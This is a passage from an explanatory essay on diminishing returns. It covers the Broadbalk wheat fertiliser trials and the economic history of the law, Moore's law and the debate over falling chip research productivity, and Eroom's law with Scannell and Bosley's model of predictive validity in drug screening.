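# Diminishing returns in technology, nature and AI scaling

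## What diminishing returns are and how they are measured

Diminishing returns are a pattern in which each further unit of effort produces a smaller improvement than the one before. Economists first described it in farming. The first bag of fertiliser adds a lot of grain to a wheat field's harvest, while the sixth adds very little. Chip makers, drug companies, weather forecasters, software testers and biologists have since found similar patterns. Diminishing returns now matter a lot in artificial intelligence, where companies pay for ever more computing power in the hope of better models. An input is whatever goes into improving a system, such as fertiliser, money, researchers' time, computing power or, for bacteria, generations.

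### A wheat field in Hertfordshire

In autumn 1843 the English landowner John Bennet Lawes and the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert sowed wheat on a field called Broadbalk, at Rothamsted in Hertfordshire. Wheat has grown on all or part of it every year since. Lawes and Gilbert divided the field into long strips and gave each its own treatment. Several strips get the same amounts of phosphorus, potassium and magnesium and differ only in nitrogen, which increases in steps of 48 kg per hectare.

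Poulton, Johnston and colleagues report the average harvests on these strips in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*. The grain figures below are their averages for a variety called Brimstone, grown between 1985 and 1990 as the second wheat crop after a two-year break. The returns are calculated from those figures.

| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Grain (tonnes per hectare) | Marginal return (kg of grain per kg of nitrogen) | Average return (kg of grain per kg of nitrogen) |
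|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | – | – |
| 48 | 4.05 | 54 | 54 |
| 96 | 5.90 | 39 | 46 |
| 144 | 6.77 | 18 | 37 |
| 192 | 7.26 | 10 | 30 |
| 240 | 7.60 | 7 | 26 |
| 288 | 7.85 | 5 | 22 |

The marginal return is the extra output that one more unit of input produces, calculated here over the latest 48 kg. The average return is the total gain so far divided by the total input. The gain excludes the 1.47 tonnes that grow without nitrogen fertiliser. Returns diminish when the marginal return falls as the input grows.

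Confusing average and marginal returns can cost a farmer money. Suppose a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as six kilograms of grain. An average return of 22 kg of grain per kilogram of nitrogen makes the full 288 kg look worthwhile, but the last 48 kg returned only 5 kg of grain per kilogram and so lost money. The average can keep rising for a while after the marginal return starts to fall, because it rises as long as the next unit returns more than the average so far.

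The Broadbalk figures need some caution. Lawes and Gilbert did not randomise or replicate their treatments, as modern trials do. Each average has a standard error of about 0.47 tonnes, which is larger than either of the last two changes in yield in the table. Strips with a long history of heavy dressings also hold more nitrogen in the soil, so the harvest does not depend only on that year's fertiliser. Still, the flattening of the yield curve is much too large to be noise, and it also appears in the next two varieties grown on the same strips, Apollo and Hereward. Across the three varieties (taking Hereward's first five years), the first 96 kg of nitrogen added between 3.9 and 4.4 tonnes of grain, while the last 96 kg added between 0.3 and 0.9.

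### From Turgot to Mitscherlich

The French administrator and economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot described this curve in 1767, in comments on another writer's prize essay. Edwin Cannan translated the passage in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (1892). Turgot compared the soil to a spring under a growing pile of equal weights. The first weight may hardly move it, the next few bend it easily, and after that it resists more and more. Near the soil's limit, "a very great expense may augment the production very little." In Turgot's account, returns rise before they fall, because seed on untilled ground is almost wasted, while a second or third tilling might multiply the crop tenfold. Lluis Argemí's *Agriculture, Agronomy, and Political Economy* (2002) credits him with the first clear statement of the law for a single piece of land.

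Nobody in England seems to have noticed this, and on Cannan's account the English economists got the idea from the Napoleonic Wars. Wheat averaged 45 shillings a quarter (eight bushels) in the 1770s and 99 shillings from 1810 to 1814, and landowners responded by enclosing and ploughing poorer ground. Witnesses told Parliament how much more it cost to grow wheat there. When Parliament then considered a new tariff on imported corn, Edward West, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all published pamphlets in early 1815 that relied on diminishing returns. Cannan could find no trace of the law in the first edition of Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, but in 1815 Malthus compared a country's land to a stock of machines of unequal quality. As demand grows, farmers have to bring the worse machines into use or work the good ones harder.

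Ricardo illustrated diminishing returns with invented numbers in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). A tenant spends £1,000 on his land and harvests 100 quarters of wheat. A second £1,000 on the same land brings 85 more, and a third brings 75. He could instead move to worse land. Ricardo supposed that the best, second-best and third-best soils would yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters.

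The German chemist Justus Liebig supplied part of the explanation for why the same land responds less and less to more of one input. A plant needs its nutrients in proportion, so a shortage of one limits what the others can do. As a farmer adds more of one nutrient, another eventually runs short. At Broadbalk between 2013 and 2018, the wheat variety Crusoe yielded 0.90 tonnes with no fertiliser and 1.02 tonnes with other nutrients but no nitrogen. It yielded 3.28 tonnes with 192 kg of nitrogen alone, and 7.16 tonnes with nitrogen and the other nutrients together.

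Taken strictly, Liebig's rule gives a yield that climbs in a straight line until another nutrient runs out, and then goes flat. Real fields bend more smoothly. In 1909 the German soil scientist Eilhard Alfred Mitscherlich proposed a formula for the bend:

y = A(1 − e^(−cx))

Here y is the yield, x is the amount of fertiliser, A is the highest yield this fertiliser can produce, c measures how quickly the crop responds, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula follows from the assumption that each extra bit of fertiliser adds yield in proportion to the remaining gap between y and A, so dy/dx = c(A − y). If one dose closes 40% of the gap, each further dose of the same size closes 40% of what remains.

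Brimstone comes fairly close to this pattern. With a ceiling of 8.1 tonnes, picked by eye, each additional 48 kg of nitrogen closes between 37% and 50% of the remaining gap. The real curve starts above zero because the soil and the air supply some nitrogen. For a later variety, Poulton and colleagues fit a similar formula, Y = A + B·R^N + C·N, where N is the nitrogen and R is a number below one. The term R^N shrinks in the same way as e^(−cx), and C·N adds a straight line that lets the curve keep rising slowly or eventually fall. Their fitted curves keep rising slowly until far beyond any dose they would recommend to a farmer.

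### Smaller gains, losses and standstill

According to the encyclopedia article *Returns, Diminishing*, the modern law holds that returns to an input diminish "eventually" if production techniques and the other inputs stay fixed. Returns can therefore rise at first, as in Turgot's comparison with a stiff spring. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) similarly allows that a farmer who spreads his work over too many acres would get an increasing return from putting more into each one. The law doesn't cover cases where all inputs grow together, so a farmer who doubles his land, labour and fertiliser may well double his harvest.

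A falling marginal return also does not have to reach zero. At the highest dose on the field, Brimstone was still giving 5 kg of grain for each extra kilogram of nitrogen. Returns are negative when more input makes the result worse, and too much nitrogen could do that. In the 1970s, before Rothamsted sprayed Broadbalk with summer fungicides, powdery mildew was worst on the plots with the most nitrogen. On one section that has gone without those fungicides since 1985, Brimstone yielded 6.26 tonnes at 144 kg of nitrogen, then 6.05, 5.93 and 6.25 at the three higher doses. These yields look like a plateau, and the dip in the middle is smaller than the standard error, so it is weak evidence of harm.

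Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns. Yields fell on every treatment at Broadbalk by the 1920s because farm workers had left for the war or the towns, and weeds took over with too few people left to hoe them. Nitrogen still worked as well as it had before.

### Three curves

Many curves bend downward in this way, and they lead to very different places.

- A logarithmic curve, y = a + b·log₁₀(x), gains the same amount, b, every time the input grows tenfold. It never stops rising, but each equal gain takes ten times the input of the last.
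- A power law, y = k·x^α, multiplies the output by the same factor every time the input grows tenfold. The exponent α sets that factor, which is 10^α. Returns diminish if α lies between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, doubling the input doubles the output.
- A saturating curve, such as Mitscherlich's, has a ceiling: a level that the system approaches and cannot pass.

Power laws can also describe errors. The exponent is then negative, and each tenfold increase in input divides the error by the same factor. The scaling laws for language models have this form.

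The numbers in the next table are made up so that all three curves start at 10.

| Input x | Logarithmic: 10 + 10·log₁₀(x) | Power law: 10·x^0.301 | Saturating: 100(1 − e^(−0.105x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 65 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 99.997 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 160 | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in input adds 10 to the output on the logarithmic curve and doubles the output on the power law. On the saturating curve, successive tenfold increases add 55, then 35, then almost nothing.

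The power law has diminishing returns even though its output steps get bigger down the column, because the input steps grow faster. Going from 1 to 10 takes 9 units of input and gains 10 units of output, or about 1.1 per unit of input. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 units and gains 40, or about 0.04 per unit.

Early results are a poor guide to which curve a process follows. The logarithmic curve and the power law agree exactly at inputs of 1 and 10, but eventually differ by more than a factor of three. The saturating curve is well above both at 100 and still above them at 1,000, but is below the power law by 10,000.

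### Better seed

All these curves apply only while the method stays the same. Returns to an input are the extra output from using more of that input with the same method, such as the extra grain from putting more nitrogen on the same seed. Returns to research effort are the improvements in method that come from more research, such as better seed.

In the late 1980s, Rothamsted grew Brimstone wheat on Broadbalk alongside Squarehead's Master, an old long-strawed variety it had last used in 1967. Brimstone's best grain yield was higher by about 1.5 tonnes per hectare where wheat grew every year, and by about 3.5 tonnes in the first crop after a break. Both varieties show diminishing returns to nitrogen, but Brimstone's yield curve is higher. Crop rotation also shifts the curve. For the wheat variety Hereward, a two-year break from wheat raised the fitted maximum yield by 2.6 tonnes per hectare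 and cut the nitrogen needed to reach it by 38 kg.

The founders of the theory, Ricardo, West and Malthus, wrongly thought that improvements in farming would come too seldom to make up for the worsening land, so that farm work would yield less and less as a country grew. Ricardo did treat improvements separately, and discussed better rotations and manures, but he expected the same result. Cannan thought this plainly false, since a steadily shrinking share of the population was feeding everybody else. Yields at Broadbalk support him. *Broadbalk mean long-term yields of winter wheat 1852-2022* (Perryman, Glendining and colleagues, 2023) gives the field's record as 13.8 tonnes per hectare, in 2014. Yields on the unfertilised strip have stayed at around 1 tonne per hectare since 1852.

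Research can also have diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, just as Ricardo's farmers plough the best land first. Economists track this with research productivity, which is the percentage growth in some measure of performance divided by the research effort that produced it. If wheat yields grow by 2% a year with 100 researchers, and a generation later by 2% a year with 400, research productivity has fallen by three quarters, even though yields are growing as fast as before. Research productivity in crop breeding has in fact been falling.

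### When the input keeps growing

How fast a system improves over the years depends on its returns and also on how fast people increase the input. Take the logarithmic curve from the table and let the input grow tenfold every five years, so that after t years x = 10^(t/5). Put that into the formula and the logarithm cancels the exponential:

y = 10 + 10·(t/5) = 10 + 2t

That is a straight line, rising two points a year for as long as the input keeps multiplying at the same rate. A chart with years on the horizontal axis would show steady progress and no sign of diminishing returns, even though the first ten points took 9 extra units of input and the fourth ten took 9,000.

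If the input instead grows by 9 units every five years, the output goes 10, 20, 22.8, 24.5, 25.7, and the same chart shows the technology's progress slowing. The relation between input and output is the same in both cases, and only how fast the input grows differs.

Whether progress over time is steady or slowing is therefore weak evidence about diminishing returns unless one also knows how the input changed. On a logarithmic curve, steady progress depends on exponential growth in the input. Once money or electricity can no longer grow tenfold every five years, progress slows, even if the technology hasn't changed. On a power law, exponential growth in the input produces exponential growth in the output, while on a saturating curve it only moves the output closer to its ceiling.

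### The choice of measure

A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% correct gains only 0.9 percentage points in accuracy, but its error rate falls tenfold, from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

Whether returns diminish can depend on how output is measured. Suppose a system's failure rate is one divided by its input, so that 100 units of input give one failure in 100 tasks, 1,000 units give one in 1,000, and 10,000 units give one in 10,000. The success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% to 99.99%, with smaller gains as it approaches 100%. But the number of tasks per failure rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, in proportion to the input, so by that measure returns don't diminish.

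The better measure depends on what people use the system for. For a single unimportant task, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% hardly matters. But if a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time at 99% per step and about 90% of the time at 99.9%.

Percentages can mislead about growth in a similar way. A yield that rises by 0.1 tonnes every year is growing at 10% when it is 1 tonne and at 1% when it is 10 tonnes. Research productivity is calculated from percentage growth, so it would fall by 90% over that period even if the same number of researchers added the same amount of grain each year.

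Even at Broadbalk, the gains from breeding depend on what is weighed. When Rothamsted weighed grain and straw together, Brimstone and Squarehead's Master produced the same total. The breeders had shifted growth from the straw to the grain. Rothamsted made the comparison because straw is sometimes worth as much as grain, and a farmer who could sell both at the same price would have gained nothing from the new variety.

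## Computer chips and the growing research effort behind them

Computer chips improved at a nearly constant rate for about half a century, but chip companies had to expand their research enormously to keep that up. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling every year. Ten years later he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. People call this trend Moore's law, although it depends on companies' efforts and is not a law of nature. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny electrical switches that are the basic parts of a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, from 2024, has 208 billion, which is close to what a doubling every two years would give.

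### Thirty years of shrinking

For the first few decades, chip makers got most of their gains by making components smaller. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why this worked so well. Suppose engineers make a transistor 30% smaller in every direction and lower its voltage by 30%. It takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the chip. It also switches about 40% faster. Its power use is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of its voltage times its switching speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half. The chip therefore has twice as many transistors, each using half the power, and runs no hotter than before.

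A single change made chips denser, faster and more efficient all at once, and engineers could repeat it every few years.

This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because the voltage could not fall much further. A transistor designed for a very low voltage never switches off completely, and its leakage current rises roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt engineers take off its switching threshold. The insulating layer inside the transistor was also only about five atoms thick by then, so electrons were passing straight through it. With the voltage stuck near one volt, packing in more transistors meant more heat from the same area. Processor speeds, which had climbed for decades, levelled off at a few billion cycles per second. Chip makers began putting several processors on a chip instead of making one faster.

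Density kept rising, but each step now needed a new invention. In 2007 Intel introduced an insulator containing the metal hafnium for the gate, the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off. The insulator could be thicker, and so leak less, without weakening the gate's control of the current. A few years later Intel turned the flat channel that carries the current into an upright fin and wrapped the gate around three sides, which improved control and reduced leakage again. The newest transistors use stacks of thin silicon sheets, with the gate surrounding each sheet. Samsung began making them in 2022, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, followed in 2025.

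### Printing finer patterns

Chip makers also have to print these shapes. They shine light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and focus it onto a silicon wafer. The smallest feature they can print is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the process. For years the industry used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). It got below that size by putting water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture, and then by printing a single layer in several passes, which adds steps and cost.

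Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML can build these machines, and chip makers began using them for mass production around 2019. ASML's latest version, High NA EUV, raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula above, it can print features 40% smaller.

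These machines cost up to $400 million each, according to *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界. TSMC had held back because it thought the productivity gain was too small for the price. In September 2026 it agreed to use them in volume production from 2030, two years after Samsung. The machines already worked by then. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten in operation at four customers and thought adoption now depended mostly on whether chip makers could justify the extra cost.

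With the standard six-inch mask, a High NA machine prints only half the usual area in one exposure, so a very large chip needs two exposures that line up perfectly. Larger masks might help. ASML expects twelve-inch masks to let each machine process 40% more, 金融界 reported. But the industry has used six-inch masks for decades, and its suppliers would have to replace a lot of equipment. TSMC aims to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be fully ready in 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the clock*).

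### The price of a new generation

TSMC put the cost of its first three factories in Arizona at $65 billion, or about $22 billion each. In March 2025 it raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, with plans for three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre.

A whole process generation, meaning the complete recipe for making chips at a new density, is harder to price. TSMC spent more than $6 billion on research in 2024, but that covers several generations at once. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that has to buy nearly everything from scratch, has estimated that it needs about 5 trillion yen, or more than $30 billion, to reach mass production of "2-nanometre" chips in 2027. (The name is a marketing term, and no part of the transistor is that small.) The estimate includes the factory as well as the research, and Rapidus gets much of the technology from IBM, so it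 is only a rough guide to what an established company pays.

Large bills like these are weak evidence of diminishing returns. A factory that costs ten times as much as an old one but makes a thousand times as many transistors makes each transistor far more cheaply. The price of a machine also includes its maker's profit, and ASML has no competitor in EUV, so the same type of machine can become more expensive without the physics becoming harder. Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, described plans to charge more for the standard EUV machines too, which could cost TSMC billions of dollars.

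### Counting researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried to measure the effort more directly by comparing the growth in chip density with the research that produced it.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment around the world. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, it uses patents to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. It then divides the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives roughly the number of skilled people the money could have hired each year. Without this step, a rise in salaries would look like a rise in effort. The division is also meant to account for declining talent, because if companies run out of brilliant researchers and hire weaker ones, the weaker ones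 should earn less and so count for less.

For the output, they took Moore's law at its word and assumed that density grew 35% a year throughout. (That is the continuously compounded rate for a doubling every two years. From one year to the next, the increase is 41%.)

Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate of chip density is assumed to have stayed constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

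The answer depends on which research is counted. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried several options in the 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

| Research counted | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 6.8% |
| Narrow: each firm's spending, scaled by the semiconductor share of its patents | 8 | 4.8% |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11 | 5.6% |
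| Broad, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26 | 7.6% |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347 | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only (narrow) | 352 | 13.6% |

The range from 8 to 26 is a better guide to the industry than the two largest figures. Much of the 347-fold figure reflects Intel's own rise. Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research, and its research spending then grew from almost nothing to the largest in the industry.

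Missing data could still inflate these figures. If Bloom and colleagues overlooked more research in the 1970s than in the 2010s, effort would seem to have grown faster than it did. They tried to avoid this by including companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles useful output. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for moderate duplication, the annual declines shrank by about a quarter.

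### How fast chip research gets harder

A fall of 6.8% a year sounds severe, but density was growing extremely fast. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues used a model in which research gets harder as the technology improves:

g_A = αA^(−β) × S

Here A is density, g_A is its growth rate, S is research effort and α is a constant. Research productivity, g_A divided by S, equals αA^(−β). The exponent β sets how quickly productivity falls as density rises. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep density doubling for ever.

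For growth to stay steady, A^(−β) × S has to stay constant. Density grows at the rate g_A, so A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A. Effort must grow just as fast to make up for it. Writing g_S for the growth rate of effort, this gives g_S = β × g_A, or

g_A = g_S / β

For chips, research effort grew at about 7% a year and density at 35%, so β is 7/35 = 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore takes about 15% more researchers than the last, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. There were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and a 15% increase compounded 21 times is about a 19-fold increase, close to the measured one.

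This is the smallest β that Bloom and colleagues found in any of their cases. For the American economy as a whole they put it above 3, so each doubling of productivity would make the next at least eight times as hard. Research productivity still fell faster in chips, because its yearly rate of decline is β times the growth rate. Chip makers achieved a doubling every two years, so even small increases in difficulty added up quickly. They kept increasing their research effort because nearly every other industry wanted better chips.

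The formula also gives a rough idea of what would have happened if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. With S fixed and density starting at 1, the equation has the solution

A = (1 + 0.07t)^5

after t years. By 2014, density would have risen about 1,000-fold instead of about 3 million-fold, and its growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%. This extrapolates a very simple model a long way, but in that model most of the improvement depended on the growth in research. Progress would have continued without it, and slowed a lot.

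### Percentages or transistors

Constant percentage growth is a demanding standard. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft that gave a 25-fold rise in effort, calls it an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip has more than 30 million times its original density, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones combined. It may not be surprising that this takes 25 times as many people.

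Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantified the same objection in 2021 in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They calculated that chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors rather than a fixed percentage, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

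Both calculations are correct and consistent with the formula for β. In the model, the number of transistors added per unit of effort is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises over time whenever β is below 1. Chip research, with a β of 0.2, therefore has increasing returns when measured in transistors and diminishing returns when measured in percentage growth.

The percentage is more useful for judging how hard it will be to keep Moore's law going. Adding 10,000 transistors would have given Intel's 1971 processor five times as many, but would make no noticeable difference to a modern one. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues printed with their essay, the economists agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said they were studying exponential growth. That is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the paper's title, because an 18-fold rise in the effort needed for each doubling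 doesn't show that engineers are running out of ideas.

The blog Nintil, which reworked the economists' data, noted that progress has slowed more by other measures, such as the speed of a single processor or calculations per dollar, than by transistor count. Research productivity would have fallen further by those other measures.

### Research with other aims

Semiconductor companies spent some of their research money on designing new products, writing software and trying to save power, rather than on making transistors smaller. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were in semiconductors, and by 2010 only 8% were. The table therefore includes a narrow measure, which reduces the 18-fold rise to 8-fold.

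Guzey and colleagues then supposed that half of the remaining research concerned other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors, which reduces the 8-fold rise to 4-fold. They also supposed that the best engineers had left for software companies, making the average chip researcher a quarter as productive, which cancels the rest of the rise. If large old companies also waste half their researchers' efforts, the useful research behind each doubling would have fallen by half. Only the first step, from 18 to 8, rests on data about the chip companies. Guzey and colleagues offered the other steps to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and thought it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling had stayed constant.

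Nintil also checked whether Intel was distorting the results. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold, so Intel may have just become inefficient. The blog therefore left out every company that designs chips and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, whose main business is manufacturing. Their research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold after dividing by wages.

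That 8-fold rise in 20 years is about 10% a year, compared with 7% in the baseline, and would make β about 0.3. Some of it comes from TSMC taking over manufacturing that other companies used to do themselves, so the true figure for the industry is probably lower. But spending on software or solar cells can't easily explain a rise this large. It seems fairly safe to say that research productivity has fallen, though exactly how much is uncertain.

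### The end of the doubling

The economists' data stop in 2014, and density has since grown more slowly. In late 2025, TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation, with an advertised density just over 1.15 times that of the 3-nanometre version it had introduced about two years earlier. Moore's law would have required density to double over that time.

Transistor counts have held up better because companies are using more silicon. Nvidia's Hopper processor of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print at once. Blackwell joins two pieces of about that size, with 104 billion transistors each. The count per processor rose to 2.6 times its earlier level in two years, but the count per piece rose only 30%. Transistors per processor have kept growing in line with Moore's law, even though growth in transistors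 per square millimetre has slowed sharply.

If density grows by a factor of 1.15 over two years, it grows about 7% a year, a fifth of the rate that Bloom and colleagues assumed. One generation from one company is a small sample, and TSMC's figure is for a typical mix of circuits, some of which shrink less than others. If the figure is representative, research productivity measured by density has fallen by another factor of five, and by more if research has increased since 2014.

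## New medicines and the rising cost of each approval

A new medicine took about 100 times as much research money in 2010 as in 1950, after adjusting for inflation. Research productivity fell more severely in medicine than in chips, where companies still added more transistors per researcher than before.

In 2012, Jack Scannell, then an equity analyst, and three colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research and development (R&D) had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

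### Drugs per billion dollars

Scannell and his colleagues divided the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the drug and biotech industry's R&D spending, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. Only drugs with new active ingredients count, so a new tablet of an old drug does not. The spending includes failed projects.

The number of drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars halved about every nine years, so it fell roughly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 (2^(60/9) ≈ 100). The cost of each drug therefore rose about 8% a year faster than inflation.

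The FDA approved 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Each approval cost more because spending rose while the number of approvals didn't fall, so the yearly count alone doesn't show the increase.

The calculation ignores the delay between spending and approval. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, put the average time from first idea to launch at 14 years, so most of a year's budget pays for drugs approved in later years. But if spending grows at a steady rate, correcting for the delay multiplies every point on the curve by the same factor and leaves the trend unchanged.

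The inflation adjustment matters more. Bloom and colleagues divided chip companies' spending by skilled wages, while Eroom's law adjusts for general prices, which rose more slowly than wages. Part of the hundredfold increase in spending per drug therefore came from higher pay for scientists, and the research effort per drug grew less than a hundredfold.

### Four causes

Scannell and his colleagues called their first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and all the Beatles' records were free. New drugs face similar competition because patents expire and copies, called generics, often end up selling for about 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antidepressants by the early 1990s, so another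 decent one would be hard to sell.

Companies therefore move on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had far less success, much as Ricardo's farmers moved on to worse land. These are diminishing returns in the strict sense, because earlier successes reduce what later research can add. Returns can diminish this way even if drugs become no harder to discover, since a new blood pressure pill, for example, could be worth little when good ones already exist.

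The second cause is cautious regulators. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which made companies prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals added more requirements, and regulators rarely dropped any. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth he would now rename this cause, because regulators mostly reflect what society expects. Few people would want to go back to the 1950s, when doctors used many patients as experimental material.

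This cause is mainly a change in the rules. A drug approved in 2010 came with far more evidence than one approved in 1950, so companies were partly paying for a better-tested product. It is also somewhat related to the first cause, because good existing treatments make it harder to justify taking a risk on a new one.

The third cause is that drug companies often responded to difficulties by adding staff and budget. They earned unusually good returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending, but today it spends more on R&D than it earns in profit. By 2018 companies were testing about 1,500 cancer compounds in people, and Scannell thinks too many cancer drugs are aimed at the same few biological targets.

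That is a problem of incentives, but diminishing returns make it expensive because, as with the farmer's fertiliser, the average return can look good even when new projects lose money.

The fourth cause is overconfidence in brute force. In the 1960s the pharmacologist James Black developed beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, partly by testing compounds on pieces of beating guinea pig heart. This was slow, but each test captured a lot of biology at once. By the 1990s companies preferred to pick a single protein as the target and screen a huge library for compounds that bound to it most strongly. Many compounds from the early screens bound very well but were bad in most other ways that matter in a drug, and chemists often couldn't fix them later. The industry had switched to a method that was worse for many diseases, which is a mistake rather than diminishing returns.

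Scannell says that the many published explanations have not been ranked well enough, and the hundredfold figure can't be divided neatly among these four. The first two also reinforce each other.

### Cheaper tools, dearer drugs

The decline is especially odd because the industry's tools improved so much. According to Scannell and Singh's *The predictive validity crisis* (2025), DNA sequencing became about 10 billion times more efficient, and X-ray crystallography, which maps the shapes of proteins, became about 10,000 times more efficient. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold.

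Most of these tools speed up the work before human trials, which is the cheaper part. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from The Century of Biology, discusses a 2024 report for the US health department that estimated this work at only 7% of out-of-pocket costs. Human trials and the studies after approval account for most of the rest. If the laboratory work became free, a company would save 7% of those costs, unless it also chose better drugs to test.

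Human trials have become much more expensive. George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the biotech company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000.

Companies also have to pay for the drugs that fail. Schuhmacher and colleagues compared the drugs that 18 large companies took into trials between 2006 and 2022 with the approvals those companies won. The average success rate was 14.3%, so a typical company tested about seven drugs for each one approved. Other studies often find a rate nearer 10%. Better laboratory tools could save companies a lot of money by raising this rate, but drugs now fail in trials more often than they did in the 1970s.

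### How well a laboratory test predicts

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain this with a mathematical model of how companies choose drugs. The model centres on predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of possible drugs matches the ranking patients would give if they could try them all. Predictive validity is measured as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

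In the simplest version, every candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a true score in patients. Both follow a bell curve. The company picks the candidates with the highest test scores, and a candidate succeeds if its true score is above some threshold. Screening more candidates lets the company be pickier.

The table applies this model to a case where one candidate in 100 would succeed in patients. It gives the share of chosen candidates that succeed.

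| Correlation between test and patients | Choosing the top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. Improving the correlation to 0.5 raises the success rate to 23% with no extra screening. The difference is larger for poor tests. With a correlation of 0.1, screening 100 times as many candidates raises the success rate only from 2.3% to 3.0%, while improving the correlation to 0.2 doubles the success rate.

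Screening has diminishing returns. At a correlation of 0.4, each tenfold increase in screening adds about seven percentage points, so returns are roughly logarithmic. Each tenfold increase adds more when the test is better.

Running several mediocre tests in a row works less well than running one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70, and a larger share of the candidates that pass are bad.

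Scannell and Bosley thought most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 in a test's predictive validity small, or indistinguishable from noise, and a tenfold increase in screening large. Managers can also count compounds easily, while nobody knows predictive validity very precisely.

### Why the best tests disappear

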